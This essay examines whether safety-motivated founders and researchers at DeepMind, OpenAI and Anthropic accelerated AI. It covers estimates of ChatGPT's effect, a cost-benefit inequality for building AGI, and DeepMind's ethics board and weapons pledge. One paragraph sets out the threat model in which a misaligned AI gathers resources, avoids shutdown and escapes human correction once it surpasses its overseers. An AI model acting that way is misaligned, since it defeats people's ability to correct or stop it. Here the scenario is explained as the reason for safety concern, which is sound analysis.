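# Safety-motivated reasoning that ended up accelerating AI capabilities

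## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match humans at most intellectual tasks. Three of the leading companies trying to build it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, exist largely because of people who feared what AGI might do. DeepMind's two scientific founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, met at a lecture on AI safety, according to the writer Sebastian Mallaby in an interview with Yascha Mounk. OpenAI's backers set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with safety as its core mission, and the researchers who left it to start Anthropic in 2021 said they wanted to put safety first. In 2023 the chief executives of all three companies (Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according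 to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas.

Critics inside and outside the field argue that people who feared advanced AI founded or staffed the companies now leading its development, and that arguments about safety helped them do it. Those arguments attracted recruits and investors who shared the fear, and gave researchers with doubts a reason to continue.

This charge differs from the popular suspicion that talk of extinction is a sales technique. David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejected that suspicion in testimony to Canada's parliament (reproduced on openparliament.ca). He said the concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. If Krueger is right, hypocrisy does not explain what happened, and the arguments themselves need to be examined.

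### Three separate claims

The charge usually combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that people motivated by safety sped up AI, that the speed-up was bad on balance, and that the reasoning behind their actions was unreliable.

Accelerating AI means bringing about a given level of capability earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. Anyone who claims that a person or organisation did this has to estimate a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if they had not acted. If a company releases a product in November that a rival would have released the following March, it has accelerated matters by four months, however large the product's effect on the world. Two people who know the field well disagreed about ChatGPT's effect in the comments beneath Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum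 where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, estimated that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment and sped up AI by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano, who had helped to develop a training method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, thought that the public would soon have discovered what language models could do anyway, and guessed 1 to 4 weeks. These are rough guesses about a single product, made within months of its release, but both men thought that it had sped up AI to some extent.

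Whether the speed-up did harm on balance depends on what one expects from AI and what else the same actions achieved. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, and thinks catastrophe unlikely, would welcome its faster arrival. People who fear catastrophe would normally want more time, but might accept less if the same actions put careful people in the lead or produced a safer kind of system. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise AI systems, raised the issue in a reply to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on how alignment researchers advanced AI. Marks granted that much of these researchers' work had made AI more valuable commercially and so drawn in investment, but he wanted a careful account of the benefits before agreeing that they had made things worse. He pointed out that current models could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't.

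Whether the reasoning was reliable is a separate question from how things turned out. A driver who races home drunk and hits nobody has still decided badly, and a careful surgeon can lose a patient. Ngo's criticism is about reliability. He says he is not confident that acceleration has been bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he does not trust himself to do. He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power.

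One commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that he could keep the two questions so far apart. The people Ngo criticises always accepted that acceleration was harmful, but thought other effects of their actions could outweigh the harm. A critic therefore has to compare the harms with the benefits to show that they reasoned badly by their own standards. The commenter allowed that a critic could avoid this comparison by showing that the arguments were so weak, or shifted so much over time, that they are better explained as rationalisation, which means finding reasons for a choice made from other motives, often without noticing. Ngo accepted the point and said he was taking this approach. It is legitimate, but it makes his case depend on judging people's motives, and outsiders have little direct evidence of those.

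### Why some people expect a catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of this fear, has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could, and likely will, kill everyone. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a decision theorist and one of the founders of the field of AI alignment. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he defines the alignment problem as how to shape the preferences and behaviour of a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone".

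The reasoning goes roughly as follows. Developers train an AI system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing out its goals line by line, and a system can behave well in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose it ends up pursuing something its developers did not intend. Having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The people watching it can notice and correct the fault while it is weaker than they are. They may be unable to once it is much better than them at planning and persuasion, and they may not get a second attempt.

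AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out what proponents conclude from this. They hold that human extinction or subjugation would dwarf every other problem, and that society must act before a superintelligent system exists because it would respond too quickly and cleverly for anyone to beat it. Many AI researchers reject at least one step of this argument. The stakes still help explain the behavior of people who accept it, because when humanity's survival is in question, even a small reduction in risk can seem to justify a great deal.

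The same people have reason to dislike acceleration, since safety research and lawmaking both take time. Hassabis said in February 2025 that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Some had done as much as anyone to speed up AI development, including Amodei and John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT.

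### How developers make a large language model

Most of the disputed decisions concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Each is a network with very many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the model to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this a very large number of times. The model learns a good deal of grammar and chemistry without being explicitly taught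 either, because both improve its predictions.

A pretrained model continues text, so when given an exam question, it may write three more questions instead of an answer. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, a smaller round of further training. They can train the model on examples of good replies, or they can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to develop. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

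Scaling means pretraining a model with more parameters, more text and more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. In January 2020 an OpenAI team published what it called scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as these inputs grow. A company could now estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying for it, so improving models became, to a fair degree, a budget decision rather than a scientific problem.

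### Capabilities work and alignment work

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities work is the research and investment that increase them, such as buying more chips or finding a training method that gets better results from the same chips. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. An alignment researcher might study how people can check a model's answers on subjects where it outperforms them, or search a network's internals for signs of deception. Many people in the field aimed for differential progress, in which safety advances faster than capabilities even if both advance.

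The same piece of work can advance both safety and capabilities. A model that follows instructions, for example, is easier to control and also easier to sell. Looking back at OpenAI's papers applying RLHF to language models, Ngo finds very little that a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done differently, and he thinks the distinction between the two kinds of research has lost most of its meaning. Marks agrees that there is no clean line, but argues that a commercial side effect doesn't prove the work was a mistake. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, he says, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably help to sell AI. That seems right, but it also means that an outsider can infer little from the label "alignment" about whether a project will slow the AI race or speed it up.

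### Consequentialist reasoning

Consequentialist reasoning judges an act by its expected results, so a good enough result can justify harmful means. It has a naive form and a sophisticated one.

A naive consequentialist acts on each explicit calculation of expected gain. For example, the treasurer of a village football club hears of a deal that would turn the club's £2,000 into £3,000 by the weekend. The rules forbid her to touch the money without a second signature, and the other signatory is away. She thinks the deal has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. The expected gain is 0.9 × £1,000 minus 0.1 × £2,000, or £700, so if she is a naive consequentialist, she takes the money.

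A sophisticated consequentialist also allows for bias, error and effects on trust. She asks where the 90 per cent estimate came from, and whether wanting to be the person who paid for the new changing rooms has biased it. If the true chance is 60 per cent, the expected gain of £700 becomes an expected loss of £200. Members who found out would also stop trusting their treasurers, even if the deal succeeded. So she keeps to the rule because of the results she expects. Someone who kept to it only because she had promised, whatever followed, would not be reasoning as a consequentialist. The disputed decisions in AI are much like hers, but their probabilities are far harder to check.

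### Events from 2009 to 2026

Accounts of this history tend to treat the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a turning point. The Hidden Forces podcast episode *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for Superintelligence* presents it as the end of any remaining hope that one safety-minded laboratory could develop AGI on behalf of everyone. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the start of an AI "arms race" to the same release.

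| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis meet in London. |
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind. |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. |
| 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit. |
| June 2017 | Christiano, Amodei and colleagues publish the method later known as RLHF. |
| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, and Microsoft invests $1 billion in the company. |
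| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish the scaling laws. |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside developers. |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| March 2023 | More than 1,000 technologists and researchers sign a letter warning of an out-of-control AI race. |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the statement on extinction risk. |
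| July 2026 | The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* pass 1,100. |
| August 2026 | Ngo publishes his essay on alignment researchers and capabilities. |

### Who makes the charge and who disputes it

Yudkowsky's version is the harshest. He writes that the launch of OpenAI wrecked humanity's chances of survival and that nothing else its backers had done in their lives could outweigh that. Habryka says in his exchange with Christiano that he had spent about two years telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, extends the charge to safety researchers at all three companies and includes his own past conduct.

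Two journalists reached similar conclusions from outside. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), which according to Big Think draws on interviews with more than 260 people, portrays OpenAI as a nonprofit with a safety mission that went on to drive an arms race. Hao argues that the race could not have started anywhere else. Ngo disagrees, because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026) and found, according to the podcast Unsupervised Learning, that Hassabis tried to prevent the race but became one of its central figures. Mallaby also writes that the scaling favoured by Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Geoffrey Irving started the race, although Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

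Christiano still stands behind his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, but he concedes that critics have a better argument against safety-minded people helping to train language models in the first place. Marks accepts more of the criticism than one might expect from someone in his job. He recognises his own approach in the choices that Ngo criticises, and says he would have to change what he works on if Ngo could show that those choices had made things worse.

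## The common form of the argument for building what one fears

The reasons that safety-minded people gave for building advanced AI varied with the year and the company, but most of them fit one pattern. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a compact version. Anthropic describes its position there as a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about it. In full, the argument has four premises:

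1. Someone will build it anyway.
2. We would be more careful than they would.
3. We will still control the system when the decisive choices come.
4. The gain from our care exceeds the harm we do by bringing AI forward and provoking rivals.

Anthropic's sentence covers replacement and care but leaves out control and cost. The conclusion does not follow without them, because a careful company that loses control of its technology before the dangerous stage has sped up AI development without any benefit.

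### What each premise asks one to believe

The replacement premise is that if we do not build powerful AI, someone else soon will. Amodei gives about the strongest version in print in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its invention was probably inevitable, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian countries would continue if every company in the democracies stopped. Joe Carlsmith explained his move from a philanthropic funder to an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of developing it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may develop it instead. He adds that the argument also has bad versions, such as wanting to be part of the action.

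Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that the "someone else" most likely to have replaced the team behind ChatGPT was other researchers nominally motivated by alignment, who justified their own work in the same way. If three laboratories each build because the other two would, each may be right about the others, yet all three could have stopped together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that AI developers are in one, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and so may not serve even the racer's own interests. Carlsmith's reply to the idea of stopping together is that some competitors say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*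 (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though the count does not show that any of them would have reached the frontier soon.

A company can easily believe the premise that it would be more careful than others. Carlsmith makes the premise more concrete by listing what a careful company could do that others might not: publish alignment research on frontier models, show the public alarming model behaviour, support regulation, and switch most of its effort to safety at the right moment. He is wary of any account that relies on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling commercial cost.

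Believing that its rivals are reckless also gives a team a reason to take less care itself. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described this effect in a 2016 model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team can skimp on safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the other teams to do the same. The model rates each team's enmity from 0 to 1. A team at 0 is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, so it has no reason to cut corners, while a team at 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The more firmly a team believes that only it can be trusted, the closer its enmity is to 1, and the more reason it has to give up some of the care that justified its entering the race.

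Careful people may lose control of an AI system if an owner or a government overrules them, if investors replace them, or if the system no longer obeys anyone. A company may also keep control and fail to use it. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial momentum.

### The argument as an inequality

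Weighing the gain against the harm means putting both in the same units, and the natural unit here is the probability of catastrophe. On this argument, one should build if

s × k × d > T × c + r

where

- s is the chance that the careful group leads at the decisive time;
- k is the chance that, if it leads, it still has control;
- d is the fall in the risk of catastrophe if a careful group leads and has control;
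- T is the number of months by which the group brings AI forward;
- c is the risk added by each month lost;
- r is the risk added by provoking rivals.

The terms on the left multiply because care helps only if the group is both in the lead and in control. The harms on the right occur whether or not the group leads. If the replacement premise holds, a rival would soon have got there anyway, so T is small.

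Take some invented numbers. A group gives itself a one in five chance of leading and an even chance of still having control if it does, and it thinks its care would then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. It expects to bring AI forward by six months, at a cost of a tenth of a percentage point per month, and to provoke nobody. The benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the cost is 6 × 0.001, or 0.006, so it should build. Small changes reverse the answer:

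| Invented case | s × k × d | T × c + r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2, k = 0.5, d = 0.1, T = 6, c = 0.001, r = 0 | 0.010 | 0.006 | Build |
| The same, but k = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.006 | Do not build |
| The same as the first, but r = 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.011 | Do not build |

With the other numbers fixed, the case for building holds only if the group has more than a 30 per cent chance of keeping control. At 50 per cent, it still fails if provoking rivals adds more than 0.4 percentage points of risk.

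The terms also depend on one another. If a laboratory's rivals are close behind, T is small, but the laboratory has little time to be careful without losing its lead. It can avoid this problem by gaining a larger lead and then using that time to be careful. Amodei proposes that democracies do this by restricting autocracies' access to chips and using the resulting lead to build powerful AI more carefully. A company that got six months ahead and then waited six months would bring T back to roughly zero, apart from whatever its progress had spurred others to do in the meantime. The argument is therefore much stronger for a company that will stop and wait than for one that only intends to stay in front.

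### Why the answer is so easy to choose

Nobody can observe any of these six terms when making the decision. Whether the group will lead and have control are facts about the future. Measuring d would require comparing a future with the careful group in front to one without it, and T also depends on what would have happened otherwise. The value of c depends on a theory of what makes AI dangerous, and r depends on how strangers will react. Even afterward, estimates of T can differ severalfold, as they did for ChatGPT.

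Models can reduce the uncertainty only a little. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to giving c a value. Gan, an economist, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. His baseline assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he calls them illustrations rather than estimates. Gan sums the danger at each moment into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, one more month of delay lowers H by about 0.083, which reduces the probability from 75 per cent to roughly 73.

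That would make c about 0.02, twenty times the invented figure. With s, k and T as before, the harm becomes 0.12, and no value of d could justify building, because d would have to be greater than 1. But Gan's month falls in the most dangerous stretch of development. A month lost years earlier, when fewer people worked on safety and had weaker models to study, may matter far less. If the danger comes at a constant rate from having a system in use, training a stronger one adds none, and safety knowledge grows steadily with calendar time, then slowing down only prolongs the exposure. In that case c is negative and acceleration is a benefit.

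There is some experimental evidence about r. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The 338 players analysed were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This finding came from exploratory analysis, and the researchers' preregistered predictions about risk levels and attitudes to risk had failed. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. The experiment gives some reason to think that r is above zero, but is little help in estimating its size. In Gan's model, adding laboratories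 makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort stays the same. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, the laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

This leaves room for wishful thinking. Someone who wants to build might put s at 0.3, k at 0.6 and d at 0.15, and get a benefit of 0.027. Someone who dislikes the idea might choose 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, and get 0.002. None of these guesses looks unreasonable by itself, yet the first result is more than thirteen times the second, and the invented cost of 0.006 lies between them. Ngo makes the same point about counterfactuals in general, arguing that there are so many ways the future could go, or the past could have gone, that people can focus on the ones that suit them. He regards this as a main source of rationalisation in the field.

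Honest mistakes can have the same effect when many groups make the calculation separately. If building is a bad idea and ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that it may apply to AI, with the least cautious developer deciding the outcome for everyone.

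### When the argument would be sound

None of this makes the argument invalid, and a group could be right to act on it. For example, a reckless company might already be working as fast as it can and be a month from a dangerous system, while a second group could get there at about the same time. The second group might have a specific test for dangerous behaviour that the reckless company refuses to use, and a charter that prevents investors from overruling its safety staff. It might also have said publicly which results would make it stop. In that case T and r are both close to zero, and there is some evidence for k and d beyond the founders' confidence in themselves. Refusing to build would then be hard to defend on safety grounds.

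Even so, the inequality compares building only with standing aside. People who fear AI could also work for a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's model, such a rule would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, while a laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Builders can fairly cite this result to show that standing aside is a weak policy. But it also makes building harder to justify, since someone with the talent and money to start a laboratory might have made a common rule more likely. Carlsmith supports this kind of restraint but does not think everyone worried about AI should work on it exclusively, partly because the extra time is useful only if people are learning how to make AI safe.

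### Differential progress as a justification

Most people in the field never founded a laboratory, but they had to decide whether to publish a training method or take a job. Many relied on a smaller version of the argument, that their work sped up capabilities a little but alignment more, and so was good on balance. Companies use this version too. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic made it a key goal to "differentially accelerate" safety work. The company acknowledged that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

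The comparison has to include the time lost by everyone working on alignment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people work on alignment, and a team of five among them finds a method that brings AGI forward by one week. All 200 lose a week, which adds up to 200 person-weeks of alignment work. To make up for that, the method has to help alignment as much as forty weeks of the team's ordinary work would. A team that compares the method's benefits only with its own lost time will miss nearly all of the loss.

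This arithmetic also assumes that all safety work is interchangeable, which some critics deny. With enough people, many experiments can run in parallel, but a new theory may need a decade of steps that each build on the last, and doubling the number of researchers won't finish it in five years. If alignment lacks that kind of theory, a lost week is a greater loss than 200 person-weeks of work, and running more experiments cannot make up for it.

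Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too purist about safety work that might advance capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. He reasons similarly that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen what it already does, but that one person's work may do enough good to outweigh this. So showing that a company does harm overall does not settle whether a particular safety researcher should work there. The researcher still has to judge the value of their own work, allowing for bias.

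According to Ngo, differential progress began as a background consideration and became a main justification as researchers increasingly defended their projects by their predicted consequences. He also finds differential progress hard to separate from looser aims, such as gaining time for later alignment work. A researcher who cannot show that a project helped alignment more than capabilities can appeal to one of those aims instead, which is even harder to check.

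## DeepMind: selling to Google in return for promised oversight

In 2009 Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, gave a lecture on the danger of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who had designed video games before earning a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, attended the lecture, and the two men first bonded over it.

A year later Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They planned to build AGI themselves so that it would be in careful hands. This was the argument of the previous section, but its premise that a less careful developer would otherwise build AGI was much weaker in 2010 than it later became. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, reports that Hassabis told a London audience that nothing in AI was working at the time, and that he had known DeepMind would have the field to itself for four or five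 years because American companies were overlooking British talent. If he was right, no reckless competitor was a few months behind, and the founders risked bringing AGI forward by a long time.

DeepMind had little money at first. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, describes how Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at a conference near San Francisco. He wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

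### The terms of the sale

By late 2012 Thiel did not want to invest more, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. According to Hodson, Hassabis had no need to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. The two accounts may both be right, because a company can have enough money for the next year or two and still be far short of what it would need to build AGI.

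Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. According to The Mainstream's *Why Demis Hassabis chose Google over Facebook despite a higher offer*, Hassabis and Suleyman used the rival bid to make Google move faster, while Suleyman drew attention to backers such as Thiel and Elon Musk. Suleyman also proposed an independent oversight board, which Facebook dismissed but Google took seriously. Google's chief financial officer, Patrick Pichette, compared AI to atomic energy. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million by this account, or $600 million by Hodson's.

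The founders gave up some money for a promise of oversight, which is some evidence that they meant what they said about safety. The sale also had a private condition that banned the use of their technology for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately from Google, with access to Google's cash and computers.

A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever created it, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, and it prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Hodson's source considered this solid legal protection rather than a cosmetic concession.

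People who worried about AI welcomed the board. Stuart Armstrong, who helped develop the model of racing teams described in the previous section, called it a positive step, according to his employer, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the previous section's inequality, selling raised s, the chance that the careful group would lead, and lowered k, the chance that it would still have control if it led. The board was supposed to bring k back up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent DeepMind had a 10 per cent chance of leading and an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, and that Google's money raised the chance of leading to 30 per cent. Selling would then be better if the founders had at least a 27 per cent chance of keeping control. But Google's money would also speed up the research. If it brought AGI forward by a further six months, with a loss of a tenth of a percentage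 point per month, as before, and a gain of ten points from care, the founders would need a 47 per cent chance of keeping control. The case for the sale therefore depended heavily on whether the board would work.

### A board that outsiders could not see

Google did not publish the names of the board's members. The board first met in August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. "How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist" (March 2026), an excerpt from Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that the meeting ended without any agreement. Musk later helped found OpenAI as a rival. He might well have done so without the meeting, but it evidently failed to persuade him that DeepMind and Google were managing AI's risks adequately.

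The Guardian asked about the board in 2017 and could not find out who sat on it or what it discussed. That October DeepMind announced a research unit called Ethics and Society, which was easy to mistake for the promised board. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) cited the Guardian in reporting that the two were separate. It also dated the board's first meeting to early 2016, several months after the meeting Mallaby describes. Perhaps the Guardian's source was counting from a later meeting, or one of the dates is wrong. Outsiders cannot settle even when the board first met, which shows how little they could know about whether anyone was overseeing DeepMind.

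Two years later, a source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer his detailed questions about the agreement but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

Some secrecy was reasonable, because a board that discusses unreleased technology cannot publish everything it hears, and members may speak more freely in private. But neither reason requires hiding who the members are. The secrecy also removed a source of pressure on Google, because journalists and staff could not complain if Google overruled decisions they never saw.

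DeepMind's work in health care tested its independence on a smaller scale. In 2016 it set up a division under Suleyman to build software that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the software needed patients' records, Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel and promised never to link the data with Google's products. One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had wanted the panel to have powers like those of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman had scoffed at this. They said Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended the panel as a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected, since its members could speak openly.

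In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and five days later it announced that the new division would absorb DeepMind's. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent and that patient data could not be used in other Google products, so it may have technically kept the promise about data. But the panel could not stop Google from absorbing the division, and Hodson asked whether Google might one day apply the same reasoning to DeepMind's work on AGI.

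### Project Mario

The founders tried to repair the arrangement well before Hodson's article. Mallaby's excerpt describes Project Mario, a secret effort that began in 2015 and aimed to win back much of the independence they had sold. One proposal was a "3-3-3" board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Google and three from outside. Google and DeepMind would each have needed the votes of two outsiders for a majority, so control of the board would have depended on who could appoint and dismiss the outsiders.

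By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points. The founders also prepared to threaten that they would raise $5 billion and leave Google. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion towards the $5 billion.

That was a lot of money for DeepMind at the time. According to Hodson, the company lost £282 million (about $360 million) in 2017, so $5 billion would have covered nearly fourteen years of such losses. But the founders would still have had to find the other $4 billion. They would also have lost access to Google's computers and the fees DeepMind charged other companies owned by Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015. Those fees came to £54 million in 2017, and the cost of frontier research was about to climb. The founders could take their colleagues with them, but not necessarily the technology, because a contract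 that stops Google from seizing intellectual property unilaterally doesn't entitle the founders to it when they resign.

They next proposed to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", which would owe its duties to the world at large rather than chiefly to a shareholder. A second term sheet, in 2018, came with a promise of $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year, or about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. If Google had signed a binding version, it would have been funding a laboratory it could not fully control.

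Google had some reason to consider this, because many employees were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson points out that Google would rather have them working for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But the offer never became a contract. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. DeepMind's leaders had asked for options including a partial spin-off or a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

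The 2021 report supports the outline of Mallaby's account, in which Google ended long negotiations over DeepMind's independence. The pledge from Hoffman and the sums in the term sheets come from Mallaby's own reporting. He had unusual access to Hassabis and spoke to about a hundred people around him, which makes him well informed about what the founders wanted and perhaps more inclined to see events as they did.

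Google tightened its control over DeepMind two years later. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an effort to "significantly accelerate" progress and avoid falling behind. Hassabis gained some power by running the combined unit. But The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* cites insiders who said that he was deeply frustrated by the merger and the commercial focus, and had considered leaving beforehand.

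### What became of the weapons pledge

Google made two promises about weapons. The first was the private term in the 2014 sale, which covered DeepMind's technology. Google published the second, which covered the whole company, in 2018 after an employee backlash against Project Maven, a defence contract. It listed four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said at the time that it would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training.

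Google removed the list in February 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) identifies Hassabis as one of two executives who wrote the accompanying statement, Google's *Responsible AI*. *Responsible AI* gives as reasons that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies should lead. It also calls for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

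Google's old principles already required it to weigh benefits against risks, but they also prohibited some uses whatever the result. The 2025 version dropped the prohibitions and kept the weighing, along with a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google would now weigh the benefits and risks of the formerly prohibited uses itself, a change it justified partly by what competitors might do.

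One can defend the change on its merits. If authoritarian states are arming themselves with AI, a democracy whose best companies refuse to help may be less safe, and when Google made its pledge in 2018 it could not anticipate how widely people would use the technology. But DeepMind's founders had wanted a restriction that would hold under this kind of pressure, and one that Google can lift when competition increases is much weaker than a ban.

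In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract bars their use for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, but gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Google therefore has little power to enforce the contract's limits, which is roughly the position DeepMind's founders were in after 2014.

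However, Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. So people inside the company could still stop a project that came close to building weapons, though they did so through a process that Google controlled and could change.

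It is unclear whether the private 2014 term had lapsed by then. Google did not mention it in its public statements of 2018 and 2025. Even if the term was still formally in force, the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain had made it hard to apply. The combined unit produced Gemini, and outsiders could not easily tell which parts of Gemini were the technology the founders had sold.

### Why the promise failed

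*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, identifies five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it has. DeepMind's board was weak on several of these, but its legal position was probably the most serious problem.

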